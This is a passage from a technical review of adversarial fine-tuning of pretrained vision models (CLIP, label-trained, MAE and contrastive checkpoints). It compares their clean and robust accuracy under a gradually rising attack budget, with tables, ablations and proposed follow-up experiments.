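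| Swin-B, labels | 56.4 / 32.1 | 79.8 / 39.5 | 35.6 / 14.2 | 72.6 / 22.9 |
| ViT-B, labels | 37.3 / 16.9 | 71.0 / 22.7 | 15.6 / 5.8 | 63.9 / 11.6 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 12.7 / 5.7 | 73.8 / 39.1 | 8.6 / 3.1 | 68.6 / 24.9 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 37.3 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 20.1 | 22.9 / 8.8 | 55.6 / 10.5 |

On Cars at 8/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B reached 90.0% clean and 55.2% robust accuracy with the schedule, compared with 85.6% and 35.9% for the label-trained one. CLIP's robust accuracy at 8/255 is almost as high as the label-trained network's at 4/255. On Aircraft, CLIP's lead in robust accuracy shrinks from 12.7 points at 4/255 to 5.7 at 8/255. On Caltech256, CLIP still trails by 4.6 points.

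The schedule raised clean accuracy in every combination of checkpoint, task and budget, but at 4/255 it gave lower robust accuracy than the fixed budget in 9 of 30 cases. All 9 involved label-trained checkpoints on Caltech256, CUB or Dogs. In these cases the network adapted at the fixed budget, so the schedule had no failure to prevent and only shortened the training at full strength.

AutoAttack results exist only for the Swin-B, on Cars and Aircraft. The 10-step attack gave robust accuracies within two points of AutoAttack's for that network, but nobody has checked whether this also holds for CLIP. To erase the CLIP ConvNeXt-B's lead on Cars, AutoAttack would have to lower its robust accuracy by 16 points more than the label-trained network's, which is unlikely for networks trained with a multi-step attack. CLIP's 5-point leads with ViT-B are less certain. Ngnawé and colleagues also don't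 report how much results vary across repeated runs, and each accuracy on Cars and Aircraft comes from only 1,000 test images.

### Does CLIP also lead in expected robustness?

Ngnawé and colleagues write expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets up to the target, as an integral:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon]}=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_0^{\epsilon}\mathrm{Acc}_{e}\,de$$

They estimate it from tests at steps of 1/255. For a target of 4/255, with A₀ for clean accuracy and A₁ to A₄ for accuracy at 1/255 to 4/255, the estimate is

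$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12A_0+A_1+A_2+A_3+\tfrac12A_4\right)$$

With the schedule at 4/255, the two ConvNeXt-B networks are almost equal by this measure. The label-trained one averages 66.6% over the five tasks and the CLIP one 65.9%, although CLIP is 3.4 points ahead in robust accuracy. CLIP loses this lead because its clean accuracy is lower, which also lowers its results at small budgets. At 8/255, CLIP is slightly ahead, at 54.9% against 54.1%. For the ViT-B networks at 4/255, CLIP leads clearly on average, at 57.1% against 46.4%, but on Dogs it is half a point behind despite its higher robust accuracy.

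The better measure depends on the attacks a user expects. Expected robustness weights every budget up to the target equally, which is reasonable if many inputs arrive unaltered or only slightly altered. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255, so robust accuracy at the full budget is the better guide against such an attacker. Expected robustness also gives more weight to clean accuracy, which the schedule improves most.

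### Why does a gradual rise work?

The timing of the strong attacks matters, and the schedule's weaker average attack is unlikely to explain its advantage. One of the study's ablations drew a new budget at random for each epoch, anywhere between zero and the target, so the average was half the target, about the same as the schedule's average over 50 epochs. Yet with random budgets up to 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B reached only 8.1% clean and 3.9% robust accuracy on Cars, against 90.9% and 74.1% with the schedule. On Aircraft it reached 7.1% and 4.3%, against 81.7% and 50.7%. Random budgets came close only on Caltech256, the easiest task, with 72.3% and 47.1% against 81.2% and 52.7%.

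Learning the task first is not enough either. Ngnawé and colleagues varied the two turning points for the Swin-B on Cars, with a target of 4/255:

| Attacks begin after epoch | Full budget from epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 5 (abrupt) | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 (abrupt) | 1.9% | 1.4% |
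| 12 | 37 (standard schedule) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |

When the attack strength jumped from zero to the full budget after 12 epochs, the Swin-B lost what it had learned and did not recover in the remaining 38 epochs. It had a low clean loss after those 12 epochs of standard fine-tuning, which limits Singh and colleagues' argument that a low clean loss gets a network through the first stage of adversarial training. Raising the strength linearly from the first epoch to the last, with no attack-free phase, came close to the standard schedule's results.

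In the same table, starting the attacks after epoch 5 and reaching full strength at epoch 25 gave robust accuracy 5.4 points higher than the standard schedule and clean accuracy 3.6 points lower. The best timing may differ between CLIP and label-trained checkpoints, and if it does, some of the smaller gaps between them could reverse.

These ablations do not separate the effect of the rising attack budget from that of the falling learning rate, which is at about 16% of its peak by epoch 37. The network trains on the strongest attacks only when each update is small, so either the slow rise of the budget or the small updates could be protecting the features. A run with the same rise and a constant learning rate would help to separate the two effects.

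### Do clean and adversarial gradients conflict?

Ngnawé and colleagues base their view that clean and adversarial loss conflict near an ordinary checkpoint on loss curves for the Swin-B on Cars. Standard fine-tuning lowered the clean loss and raised the adversarial loss. At a fixed budget, the adversarial loss hardly fell during the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss stayed almost equal to it. With the schedule, the clean loss fell early, and by about epoch 37 the adversarial loss was about as low as in the fixed-budget run. The researchers conclude that the two methods probably settle in different local minima.

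At a fixed attack strength, the two losses are nearly equal and accuracy is near zero at this stage, so the network is probably stuck giving almost the same output for every image, as can also happen when training starts from random weights. A network with a new, random final layer has not yet learned to classify the images, so giving the same output for all of them makes its predictions no worse. If it trains on unaltered images first, it would lose accuracy by doing this.

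The idea of conflicting gradients comes from *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023). The paper measures the cosine similarity between two gradients with respect to the backbone's weights, one of the cross-entropy on unaltered images and one of the TRADES penalty. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It was very low on a dataset of textures, and a method with slightly higher similarity also had slightly higher robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues argue that the conflict makes training unstable and sensitive to the learning rate.

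Xu and colleagues' measurement does not directly apply here, because they used adversarially pretrained ResNets and no CLIP checkpoints. Classic adversarial training also has no separate penalty term. Its single loss can fall either when the network classifies better or when the attack does less damage, so its gradient may agree with the clean gradient even where the gradient of the TRADES penalty does not.

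The Swin-B loss curves are consistent with a conflict, but they show the combined result of many updates, not the direction of any one. For CLIP, there are no gradients or loss curves to support this explanation. To explain CLIP's greater sensitivity this way, we would need evidence that the conflict is stronger in CLIP checkpoints than in label-trained ones. Computing both gradients on the first few batches for all six checkpoints would test this with little compute.

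### Does overlap with ImageNet explain where CLIP leads?

CLIP does best, relative to label-trained checkpoints, on Cars and Aircraft. One possible reason is that ImageNet-1k has only broad classes for these tasks, such as "sports car" and "airliner", while web captions often name the make and model. But ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred dog breeds, dozens of birds and many of the everyday objects in Caltech256. For tasks with these classes, a network that learned ImageNet labels already separates many of the target classes before fine-tuning begins.

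Stanford Dogs is an extreme case because its images come from ImageNet. The label-trained checkpoints may have seen some of the test images, with their breeds, during pretraining. Their clean accuracy on Dogs is 7.5 points higher than CLIP's in both architectures, and part of that gap may come from memorized images. This possible advantage makes CLIP's near-tie in robust accuracy with ConvNeXt-B more impressive.

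CLIP's lead in robust accuracy follows the expected pattern fairly well. With ViT-B, it leads by 39.5 points on Cars and 20.7 on Aircraft, but by 12.0 on CUB and about 5 on Dogs and Caltech256. With ConvNeXt-B, it leads by 16.4 points on Cars and 12.7 on Aircraft, and trails on the other three. The larger lead on Cars than on Aircraft fits the results in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, where the original CLIP network recognised 52.1% of cars and 20.1% of aircraft without fine-tuning.

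On Imagenette, whose ten classes all come from ImageNet, the label-trained ConvNeXt-B reached 97.8% clean and 88.4% robust accuracy at a fixed budget of 4/255, and 99.3% and 88.2% with the schedule. The schedule seems to add little when pretraining already covered the classes. But the ten classes are also easy to learn because they are so different from each other, which could explain the result just as well.

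However, class overlap cannot explain why CLIP fails at a fixed attack strength. If pretraining on the classes protected a checkpoint, CLIP should have done well on Cars, but it ended at 2.8%. The label-trained ConvNeXt-B reached 69.6%, even though it had learned no labels for individual car models from ImageNet-1k. At most, overlap helps explain how checkpoints rank once training has succeeded.

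Even that is a conjecture, which Ngnawé and colleagues did not test. It rests on only five tasks, and the checkpoints differ in more than their classes. CLIP learned from far more images, so the size or variety of its data could matter more than what the captions name. One could test the conjecture directly by removing the overlapping classes from ImageNet, repeating the label pretraining and checking whether the lead on Dogs and Caltech256 disappears.

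### Why did CLIP do well at a fixed budget in the other benchmark?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested the same two ConvNeXt-B checkpoints at a fixed budget of 4/255 and found them about level, with CLIP one point ahead under classic adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues found CLIP far behind at the same budget, with an average clean accuracy of 24.1% against 61.1%. The studies share several researchers and use similar code and attacks, but they differ in some important conditions:

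| Condition | Ngnawé and colleagues | *A Guide to Robust Generalization* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | classic adversarial training | classic adversarial training and TRADES |
| Tuning | 30 minutes, judged by clean accuracy | 140 minutes, judged by the training loss under attack |
| Learning rates | one for the network | separate for backbone and final layer |
| Tasks | Aircraft, Cars, CUB, Dogs, Caltech256 | Aircraft, Cars, flowers, pets, land use, Caltech101 |
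| Main test | 10-step APGD | clean images, corruptions and AutoAttack under three norms |

The loss cannot explain the disagreement over ConvNeXt-B, because CLIP was also competitive there with classic adversarial training. The loss matters more for ViT-B, where CLIP did worse than supervised ImageNet-1k pretraining under classic adversarial training but not under TRADES. Like TRADES, the schedule's attack-free phase lets a network learn the task from unaltered images.

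The choice of tasks explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. If the CLIP ConvNeXt-B had also failed on Cars and Aircraft in the benchmark, scoring about 3% in all ten tests on these two datasets, it would have needed an average of 76% in the other 20 tests to reach its total of 15.42 out of 30. Most of those 20 tests were under attack or corruption, and the best of all 80 combinations averaged 66% over the full set. The other four datasets may be easier, so 76% is not impossible, but the network more likely learned at least one of the two tasks it failed in the later study.

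Tuning is therefore the most plausible remaining explanation. Clean accuracy barely distinguishes one setting from another during a search when every setting keeps it near zero for 25 epochs or more, and thirty minutes allows two full runs at most. Using a low learning rate for the backbone and a high one for the final layer could also help by letting the new layer learn the classes before the attacks damage the pretrained features.

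Earlier work suggests that tuning and a gradual schedule can partly replace each other. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that adversarial training is more sensitive to the learning rate at large attack budgets, and that raising the budget gradually worked well over a wider range of rates. It sped up training at small learning rates and prevented divergence at large ones. Those experiments used small networks on handwritten digits, so they support the explanation only by analogy.

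The settings that Ngnawé and colleagues found for CLIP produced 74.1% robust accuracy on Cars when the attack strength rose gradually, so they may just have been too aggressive for a run that uses the full attack strength from the start. Even runs with identical settings can vary when training is close to failure. For the Swin-B on Cars at a fixed budget of 8/255, the paper reports clean accuracies of 13.2% and 6.5% in different places.

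Other work confirms that CLIP features can withstand training at a fixed attack strength. *Robust CLIP* (2024) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs at fixed strengths of 2/255 and 4/255, with ten attack steps. At 2/255, its own method kept clean performance close to the original network's. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used the same approach at 4/255 on several networks pretrained on LAION-2B, including a ConvNeXt-B.

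These runs had two advantages over fine-tuning on Cars. They used more attacked images, about 2.6 million in two epochs on ImageNet compared with 350,000 in 50 epochs on Cars. They also did not need a new final layer with random weights. *Robust CLIP* trains the network without labels to give an attacked image the features that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one, so the training target is meaningful from the first update.

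Running Heuillet and colleagues' settings in the later study's code could settle most of the disagreement. They published the best settings they found for every checkpoint and dataset, including the CLIP ConvNeXt-B on Cars and Aircraft. Training with these settings once at a fixed attack strength and once with the later study's gradual schedule would show whether CLIP needs the gradual rise or only a better learning rate.

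## How do masked-autoencoder and contrastive checkpoints respond to adversarial training?

Ngnawé and colleagues tried their gradual schedule only on label-trained and CLIP checkpoints, so its effect on networks that learned from images alone is unknown. Most of the evidence on those networks comes from papers that propose adversarial pretraining and include an ordinary checkpoint as a baseline. In these papers, MAE is a clearly better starting point than random weights, and on ImageNet it also beats label prediction. Ordinary contrastive pretraining raises clean accuracy a little and robust accuracy hardly at all.

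### MAE against labels on ImageNet

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, an MAE ViT-B finished a few points behind one trained on ImageNet-1k labels. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite order for the smaller ViT-S when the target task was ImageNet-1k itself. They compared random weights, a public checkpoint trained on ImageNet-1k labels, and their own MAE checkpoint, pretrained for 800 epochs. They then adversarially trained each network for 100 epochs using one-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at the same budget on 5,000 validation images. The last row shows MIMIR, their own method, which adds attacks to MAE pretraining.

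| Starting point for ViT-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-1k labels | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| MAE | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| MIMIR | 71.0% | 37.2% |

Starting from MAE gives about 4 points more clean and robust accuracy than starting from random weights. MAE also beats the label-trained checkpoint by 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy, although both were pretrained on the same images. Results vary little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.14 points for clean accuracy and 0.08 points under PGD across three MIMIR runs. With 5,000 test images, each robust accuracy also has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 1.9-point lead is probably real but not certain.

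The weak training attack is a bigger concern. When Xu and colleagues replaced one PGD step with two APGD steps, MIMIR's robust accuracy rose from 37.2% to 42.9%, a gain about as large as the whole range in the table. Singh and colleagues' label-trained ViT-S reached 39.1% after 50 epochs with two APGD steps, more than MAE reached here. Nobody has published the matching MAE run, so MAE's lead over labels might shrink or grow with a stronger attack.

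One-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand only the one-step attack. This happened to a variant of MAE with attacked inputs, whose robust accuracy fell to 19.3% with one-step training but reached 36.9% with two-step training. No row in the table shows such a collapse, but a mild form could still have lowered some of the results by a point or two.

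The fine-tuning settings may also favour MAE. The paper lists a single set, close to those commonly used for MAE, in which each layer learns at 65% of the rate of the layer above it. The first of the network's twelve blocks therefore learns at less than 1% of the top rate. A label-trained checkpoint might do better with different rates.

Xu and colleagues mention a contrary result for masked pretraining. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k with SimMIM, another masked method, did about as well under adversarial training as models that started from random weights.

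### MAE on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments cover more networks but do not use ImageNet checkpoints. Xu and colleagues pretrained each network with MAE on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs, then adversarially fine-tuned it for 100 epochs using ten-step PGD with a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

| Network | MAE: clean | MAE: 20-step PGD | MAE: AutoAttack | MIMIR: clean | MIMIR: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
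| ViT-T | 79.9% | 48.6% | 44.3% | 84.8% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S | 86.0% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 88.1% | 53.2% |
| ViT-B | 88.9% | 57.0% | 52.4% | 89.3% | 54.6% |
| ConViT-T | 75.5% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 80.7% | 45.0% |
| ConViT-S | 86.4% | 54.8% | 51.1% | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| ConViT-B | 89.0% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 89.3% | 55.6% |

The MAE networks' accuracy is 3.6 to 4.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. Running PGD for 100 steps lowers it by less than half a point, so more steps would not have found most of the extra errors that AutoAttack finds. The gap is also wider than the two points that Ngnawé and colleagues measured on the Swin-B, so PGD figures for MAE networks should be discounted more.

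In the same paper, a ViT-S adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 300 epochs reached 75.4% clean accuracy and 26.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Starting from the MAE checkpoint raised these figures by 10.6 and 24.3 points with a third as many adversarial epochs. That gap is far larger than the 4 points on ImageNet, probably because vision transformers learn poorly from random weights on small datasets, as Mo and colleagues also found.

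The 52.4% that Xu and colleagues report for MAE's ViT-B isn't directly comparable with the 50.0% that Mo and colleagues reached from an ImageNet checkpoint trained on labels. Xu and colleagues added five million generated images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and split each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. When they used 4 by 4 patches instead, MIMIR's ViT-S lost 5.6 points under PGD, more than twice the 2.4-point difference between the two papers.

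### What does ordinary MAE lack?

MIMIR changes MAE in two ways. An attack first alters the visible patches to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, and the network then has to rebuild the original, unaltered image from them. A second term penalises features that reveal too much about the attacked input. With f_e for the encoder, f_d for the decoder, z for the encoder's features and I for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, the objective is

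$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_d(f_e(x+\delta))-x\big\|^2+\lambda\, I(x+\delta,\,z)\Big]$$

The idea is that reconstruction is harder for the decoder when the encoder's features contain the perturbation δ, so training should teach the encoder to remove it. Ordinary MAE doesn't train the encoder to do this, since its inputs contain no perturbations.

An ablation with ViT-T, a very small transformer, tests the two changes separately. After 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ordinary MAE reached 69.0% clean accuracy and 42.3% under PGD. Pretraining on attacked inputs raised these to 74.7% and 46.3%, about three quarters of the total gain, and adding the penalty raised them to 76.3% and 47.6%. A one-step attack during pretraining worked slightly better than a ten-step attack.

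MIMIR's advantage over MAE shrinks for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, its lead under AutoAttack is 8.7 points for ViT-T, 2.7 for ViT-S and 2.1 for ViT-B. Its lead in clean accuracy for ViT-B is under half a point. The ViT-T figure looks doubtful, because the MIMIR ViT-T scores slightly higher under PGD than the much larger MIMIR ViT-S.

MIMIR's advantage over MAE may have little to do with robustness in its pretrained features. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S on unaltered images only, accuracy under PGD stayed below 1% for both methods, so either the pretrained features had hardly any robustness or standard fine-tuning erased it. Yet MIMIR had higher clean accuracy on ImageNet, by 3.0 points after 5 epochs and by 1.2 points after the longest run. MIMIR therefore seems to help partly by producing features that a classifier can use quickly, and its attacked inputs may help simply by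 making the reconstruction task harder.

Changing the architecture can provide much of the benefit of MIMIR's masked pretraining with attacks. For the plain ViT-B on ImageNet, MIMIR reached 54.3% robust accuracy after 300 epochs, four points more than Singh and colleagues got from a label-trained checkpoint. With a ConvStem, the label-trained checkpoint reached 54.7% and MIMIR reached 54.0%. MIMIR rose to 55.1% when the stem was also pretrained with MIMIR. On ConvNeXt-T, the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points. If masked pretraining with attacks makes so little difference there, ordinary MAE is unlikely to add much.

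### Does MAE need longer fine-tuning?

MAE does poorly in linear probing but well after fine-tuning, which suggests that its features may need long training before they support a good classifier, especially when attacks perturb every training image.

The two comparisons with labels fit this hypothesis. MAE trailed in the benchmark, whose runs on small datasets made about 50 to 350 weight updates, but led on ImageNet, where 100 epochs amount to about 125,000 updates. Its performance in standard fine-tuning on ImageNet is also consistent with the hypothesis. MAE's ViT-S improved from 69.5% clean accuracy after 5 epochs to 77.5% at the end of the longest run, closing more than half its gap to MIMIR.

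But the two comparisons differed in more than training length. They also used different network sizes, learning rates and training attacks, and the ImageNet comparison used the same images for pretraining and fine-tuning. DINO's benchmark result is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its features suit linear classification better than MAE's, so it should have had the advantage in short runs, but it did far worse.

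Xu and colleagues vary the length of adversarial fine-tuning only for MIMIR. On CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, a MIMIR-pretrained ViT-S reached nearly the same accuracy after 5 or 10 epochs as after 100. Repeating the test with ordinary MAE would show directly whether it needs longer fine-tuning.

The paper includes ordinary MAE runs of two lengths for ViT-T on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 69.0% after 50 epochs and 79.9% after 100, while accuracy under PGD was 42.3% and 48.6%, respectively. However, the two runs also used different learning rates. For MIMIR's ViT-T, a higher learning rate alone raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 85.6% within 50 epochs, so the extra epochs may have contributed little to MAE's improvement.

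The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A good test would be to adversarially fine-tune MAE and label-trained versions of one network for 5, 20, 100 and 300 epochs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each length. If the hypothesis is right, the label-trained network should do better in the shorter runs and MAE in the longer ones. A few epochs of standard fine-tuning before adversarial training might also help MAE, for the same reason they help CLIP.

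### Contrastive checkpoints in the early papers

The direct evidence on ordinary contrastive checkpoints dates from 2020 and comes from small networks on CIFAR-10. It followed work on older self-supervised tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pretrained networks on three of these:

- Selfie hides patches of an image and asks the network to pick the right patch for each gap.
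- Rotation asks by what multiple of 90 degrees someone has turned the image.
- Jigsaw asks for the order of shuffled patches.

Chen and colleagues got their best single result from Selfie pretraining with attacks, which improved on adversarial training from random weights by 3.8 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of clean accuracy. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning, and that pretraining with attacks mainly shortens the fine-tuning. These gains came from robust checkpoints and don't carry over to ordinary ones.

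Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, replaced these tasks with SimCLR. Their ablation is the most useful early comparison because it includes ordinary SimCLR. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, then adversarially fine-tuned it for 25 epochs using TRADES with a penalty weight of 6. They measured robust accuracy under PGD.

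| Starting point for ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.9% | 49.4% |
| Selfie with attacks | 80.1% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary SimCLR | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| SimCLR, both views attacked | 78.7% | 50.1% |
| SimCLR, one view attacked | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| SimCLR, an ordinary pair and an attacked pair | 82.2% | 52.8% |

Starting from ordinary SimCLR weights instead of random ones raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.6 points. On 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point, so the robust gain could be chance, but the clean gain probably isn't. SimCLR was pretrained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a larger pretraining set, which is the usual reason to download a checkpoint.

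Pretraining with attacks did not always beat ordinary pretraining. Ordinary SimCLR matched Selfie pretrained with attacks in robust accuracy and beat it by 1.5 points in clean accuracy. Attacking both SimCLR views barely raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. Only the versions that left at least one view unattacked raised robust accuracy by two points or more.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, used attacks in pretraining for all their baselines, so they did not test adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary SimCLR or MoCo checkpoint. One baseline, a ResNet-18 adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-10 labels, reached 79.9% clean accuracy and 49.9% under PGD after the same kind of 25-epoch fine-tuning. That is no better than ordinary SimCLR in Jiang and colleagues' table,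 although the two results come from different papers.

Fan and colleagues also retested the best network from the table under AutoAttack, and its robust accuracy was 49.3% instead of 52.8%. Nobody ran AutoAttack on the network that started from ordinary SimCLR. If it lost a similar amount, its true robust accuracy would be around 46% to 47%, and its small lead over random weights could disappear or grow.

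Fan and colleagues also used an ordinary SimCLR network to create substitute labels for adversarial pretraining, by grouping the training images according to their SimCLR features. With ten groups, clean accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.3% and robust accuracy from 48.9% to 50.1%, measured after training only a linear classifier. Contrastive features evidently contain class information that helps robust training, even when the network that produced them is not itself robust.

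### Does invariance to augmentation help against attacks?

Jiang and colleagues chose contrastive learning because it encourages stable features. But they say it is unsurprising that ordinary SimCLR has little effect on robust accuracy, since its pretraining includes no attacks. Its features seem to be stable only under the kinds of change used in pretraining.

A rough calculation shows why. For a small change δ, the features move by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of the features' derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Training on mild colour changes makes this movement small in the directions that colour changes produce. An attack looks for the worst direction of all:

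$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|J\delta\|$$

A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, one for each pixel value, while a colour change depends on only a few numbers. Contrastive training can leave J large in nearly all the other directions. Crops change the image too much for this approximation to hold, but they are also a narrow family of changes.

The best evidence comes from the combined network in the last row of the table, which was trained to match both ordinary and attacked pairs. Its two branches share all convolutional weights and differ only in their batch normalisation layers, which rescale features. Jiang and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on each branch. On the ordinary branch, the classifier reached 91.0% clean and 0.2% robust accuracy, and training it adversarially raised robust accuracy only to 0.3%. On the attacked branch,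 the adversarially trained classifier reached 74.2% clean and 44.2% robust accuracy. After a thousand epochs of matching augmented views, the ordinary branch had practically no robustness, even though it shared its convolutional weights with a fairly robust branch.

Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network then removed almost all of the difference. Starting with the ordinary branch's normalisation gave 82.5% clean and 52.4% robust accuracy, compared with 82.2% and 52.8% for the other branch. A checkpoint can therefore have no robustness in linear probing and still be a good starting point, as long as its weights are easy to adapt. But attacks had already helped to shape the weights here, which is not true of an ordinary SimCLR checkpoint.

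Strong augmentation may even make it harder for a model to learn to resist attacks. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, attacking the augmented views during pretraining gave at most 43.5% robust accuracy. Attacking the unaltered image and using it as a third view gave 50.2% and raised clean accuracy by 6 points. They argue that training against attacks on heavily cropped views prepares a model poorly for attacks on whole images. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method, DynACL, which addresses a related problem by starting with strong augmentation and gradually weakening it, so that the training images come to resemble the test images.

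Newer networks also handle ordinary distortions better than attacks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* cites evidence that six self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, BYOL and DINO, make networks more robust to image corruptions. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), the small DINOv2 transformer performed well on flipped, blurred, compressed and greyscale images, but a plain PGD attack ruined its results on every measure.

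The second hypothesis, that invariance to augmentation does not give invariance to attacks, holds up well for networks before adversarial fine-tuning. The only direct test of whether invariance to augmentation makes the later training easier used SimCLR on CIFAR-10. It suggests a small benefit for clean accuracy and little or none for robust accuracy. The test covered one small convolutional network and one pretraining method, and nobody has repeated it with MoCo v3, whose features withstood small attacks better than SimCLR's.

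### DINOv2 and other recent checkpoints

A limited search found no study that adversarially fine-tunes DINOv2, DINOv3 or another recent label-free checkpoint and compares it with MAE, CLIP or checkpoints pretrained with labels under the same conditions. The 40 checkpoints in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* do not include DINOv2. It would be an obvious candidate, since it is popular, public and does very well in linear probing.

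Recent papers mostly protect DINOv2 by means other than adversarial training. *Robustness Tokens* adds ten trained tokens to the transformer's input. The method needs only 1,600 ImageNet images and covers all eight public DINOv2 models. The paper also calls the study of adversarial training for DINOv2 "a very urgent one". *Beyond Classification* examines a diffusion model that cleans the image first. Using little noise preserves accuracy on unaltered images, but the stronger noise that might stop an attack also lowers performance. *Dithering Defense* (2026) dithers the image first, which reduces the number of colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

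These papers have a practical reason to leave the backbone unchanged. One DINOv2 network can serve classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval at once, each with its own small output layer. Adversarial fine-tuning for one task would change the features that all the others depend on. *Dithering Defense* similarly notes that the image encoder in PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, is frozen, and that adversarially training the encoder would require retraining the whole model.

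There is still no comparison of DINOv2 with the other checkpoints after adversarial training, and neither its strong clean results nor its weakness under PGD can substitute for one. A fair test would need both a fixed and a gradually rising attack strength, because CLIP's results depended so much on the schedule. It would also need to account for patch size, because the small DINOv2 model uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, while the standard ViT-S and ViT-B networks in these comparisons use 16 by 16.

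## How much of what pretraining taught survives adversarial fine-tuning?

A checkpoint can lose three things in adversarial fine-tuning. It may end up less accurate on the target task than it would have been after standard fine-tuning. It may lose its lead over other checkpoints. It may also lose abilities that the target task never used, such as CLIP's ability to recognise classes it knows only by name. A checkpoint can keep most of one and lose most of another, so each needs to be measured separately.

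### Retained accuracy and surviving lead

Let s be a checkpoint's clean accuracy on the target task after standard fine-tuning, and r its clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. For a checkpoint A, the retained accuracy is

$$R_A=\frac{r_A}{s_A}$$

For A and a rival B with the same architecture and the same two kinds of training, the surviving lead is

$$S_{AB}=\frac{r_A-r_B}{s_A-s_B}$$

This is the surviving share from the first section, with a second checkpoint in place of random weights. A value of 1 means A keeps its whole lead, 0 means a tie, and a negative value means B has overtaken A. If both checkpoints keep the same fraction of their accuracy, the lead shrinks to that fraction of its original size, so a surviving lead of 90% may mean only that both lost a tenth of their accuracy.

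Few papers include all four runs. The experiments of Xu and colleagues with ViT-S on ImageNet-1k, in *MIMIR*, come closest. Their MAE checkpoint reached 77.5% clean accuracy at the end of the longest standard run, and 70.0% after 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255. The rival is MIMIR, their version of MAE with attacks in pretraining, which reached 78.7% and 71.0%. This gives

$$R_{\text{MAE}}=\frac{70.0}{77.5}=90.3\%,\qquad R_{\text{MIMIR}}=\frac{71.0}{78.7}=90.2\%,\qquad S=\frac{71.0-70.0}{78.7-77.5}=83\%$$

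The retained accuracies are fairly reliable, but the percentage of the lead that survives is not, because both leads are so small. If chance had moved each lead by 0.3 points in opposite directions, that percentage could be anywhere from 47% to 144%. MIMIR is also a robust checkpoint, so the example doesn't show how much of a lead between two ordinary checkpoints would survive.

Standard fine-tuning also erases some of what a checkpoint learned in pretraining, so it isn't a neutral baseline either. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned it on unaltered Caltech256 images, and tested it every 50 steps at first. Clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under 15-step PGD at 1/255 rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

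Robust accuracy rises early partly because the network is still learning the task. Li and colleagues suggest that it later falls because the network picks up patterns in the new dataset that raise clean accuracy but fail under attack. Methods that train small modules in or near the attention layers lost robust accuracy slightly more slowly than full fine-tuning. None of this robustness would matter much at 4/255, but its decline shows that some of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself.

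### Do leads over rivals survive?

*Battle of the Backbones* ranks public checkpoints after ordinary training, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* ranks them after adversarial fine-tuning. Both rank a ConvNeXt-B trained with labels on the larger ImageNet first overall. Both rank a ConvNeXt-T first among networks with up to about 30 million weights, excluding very small ones.

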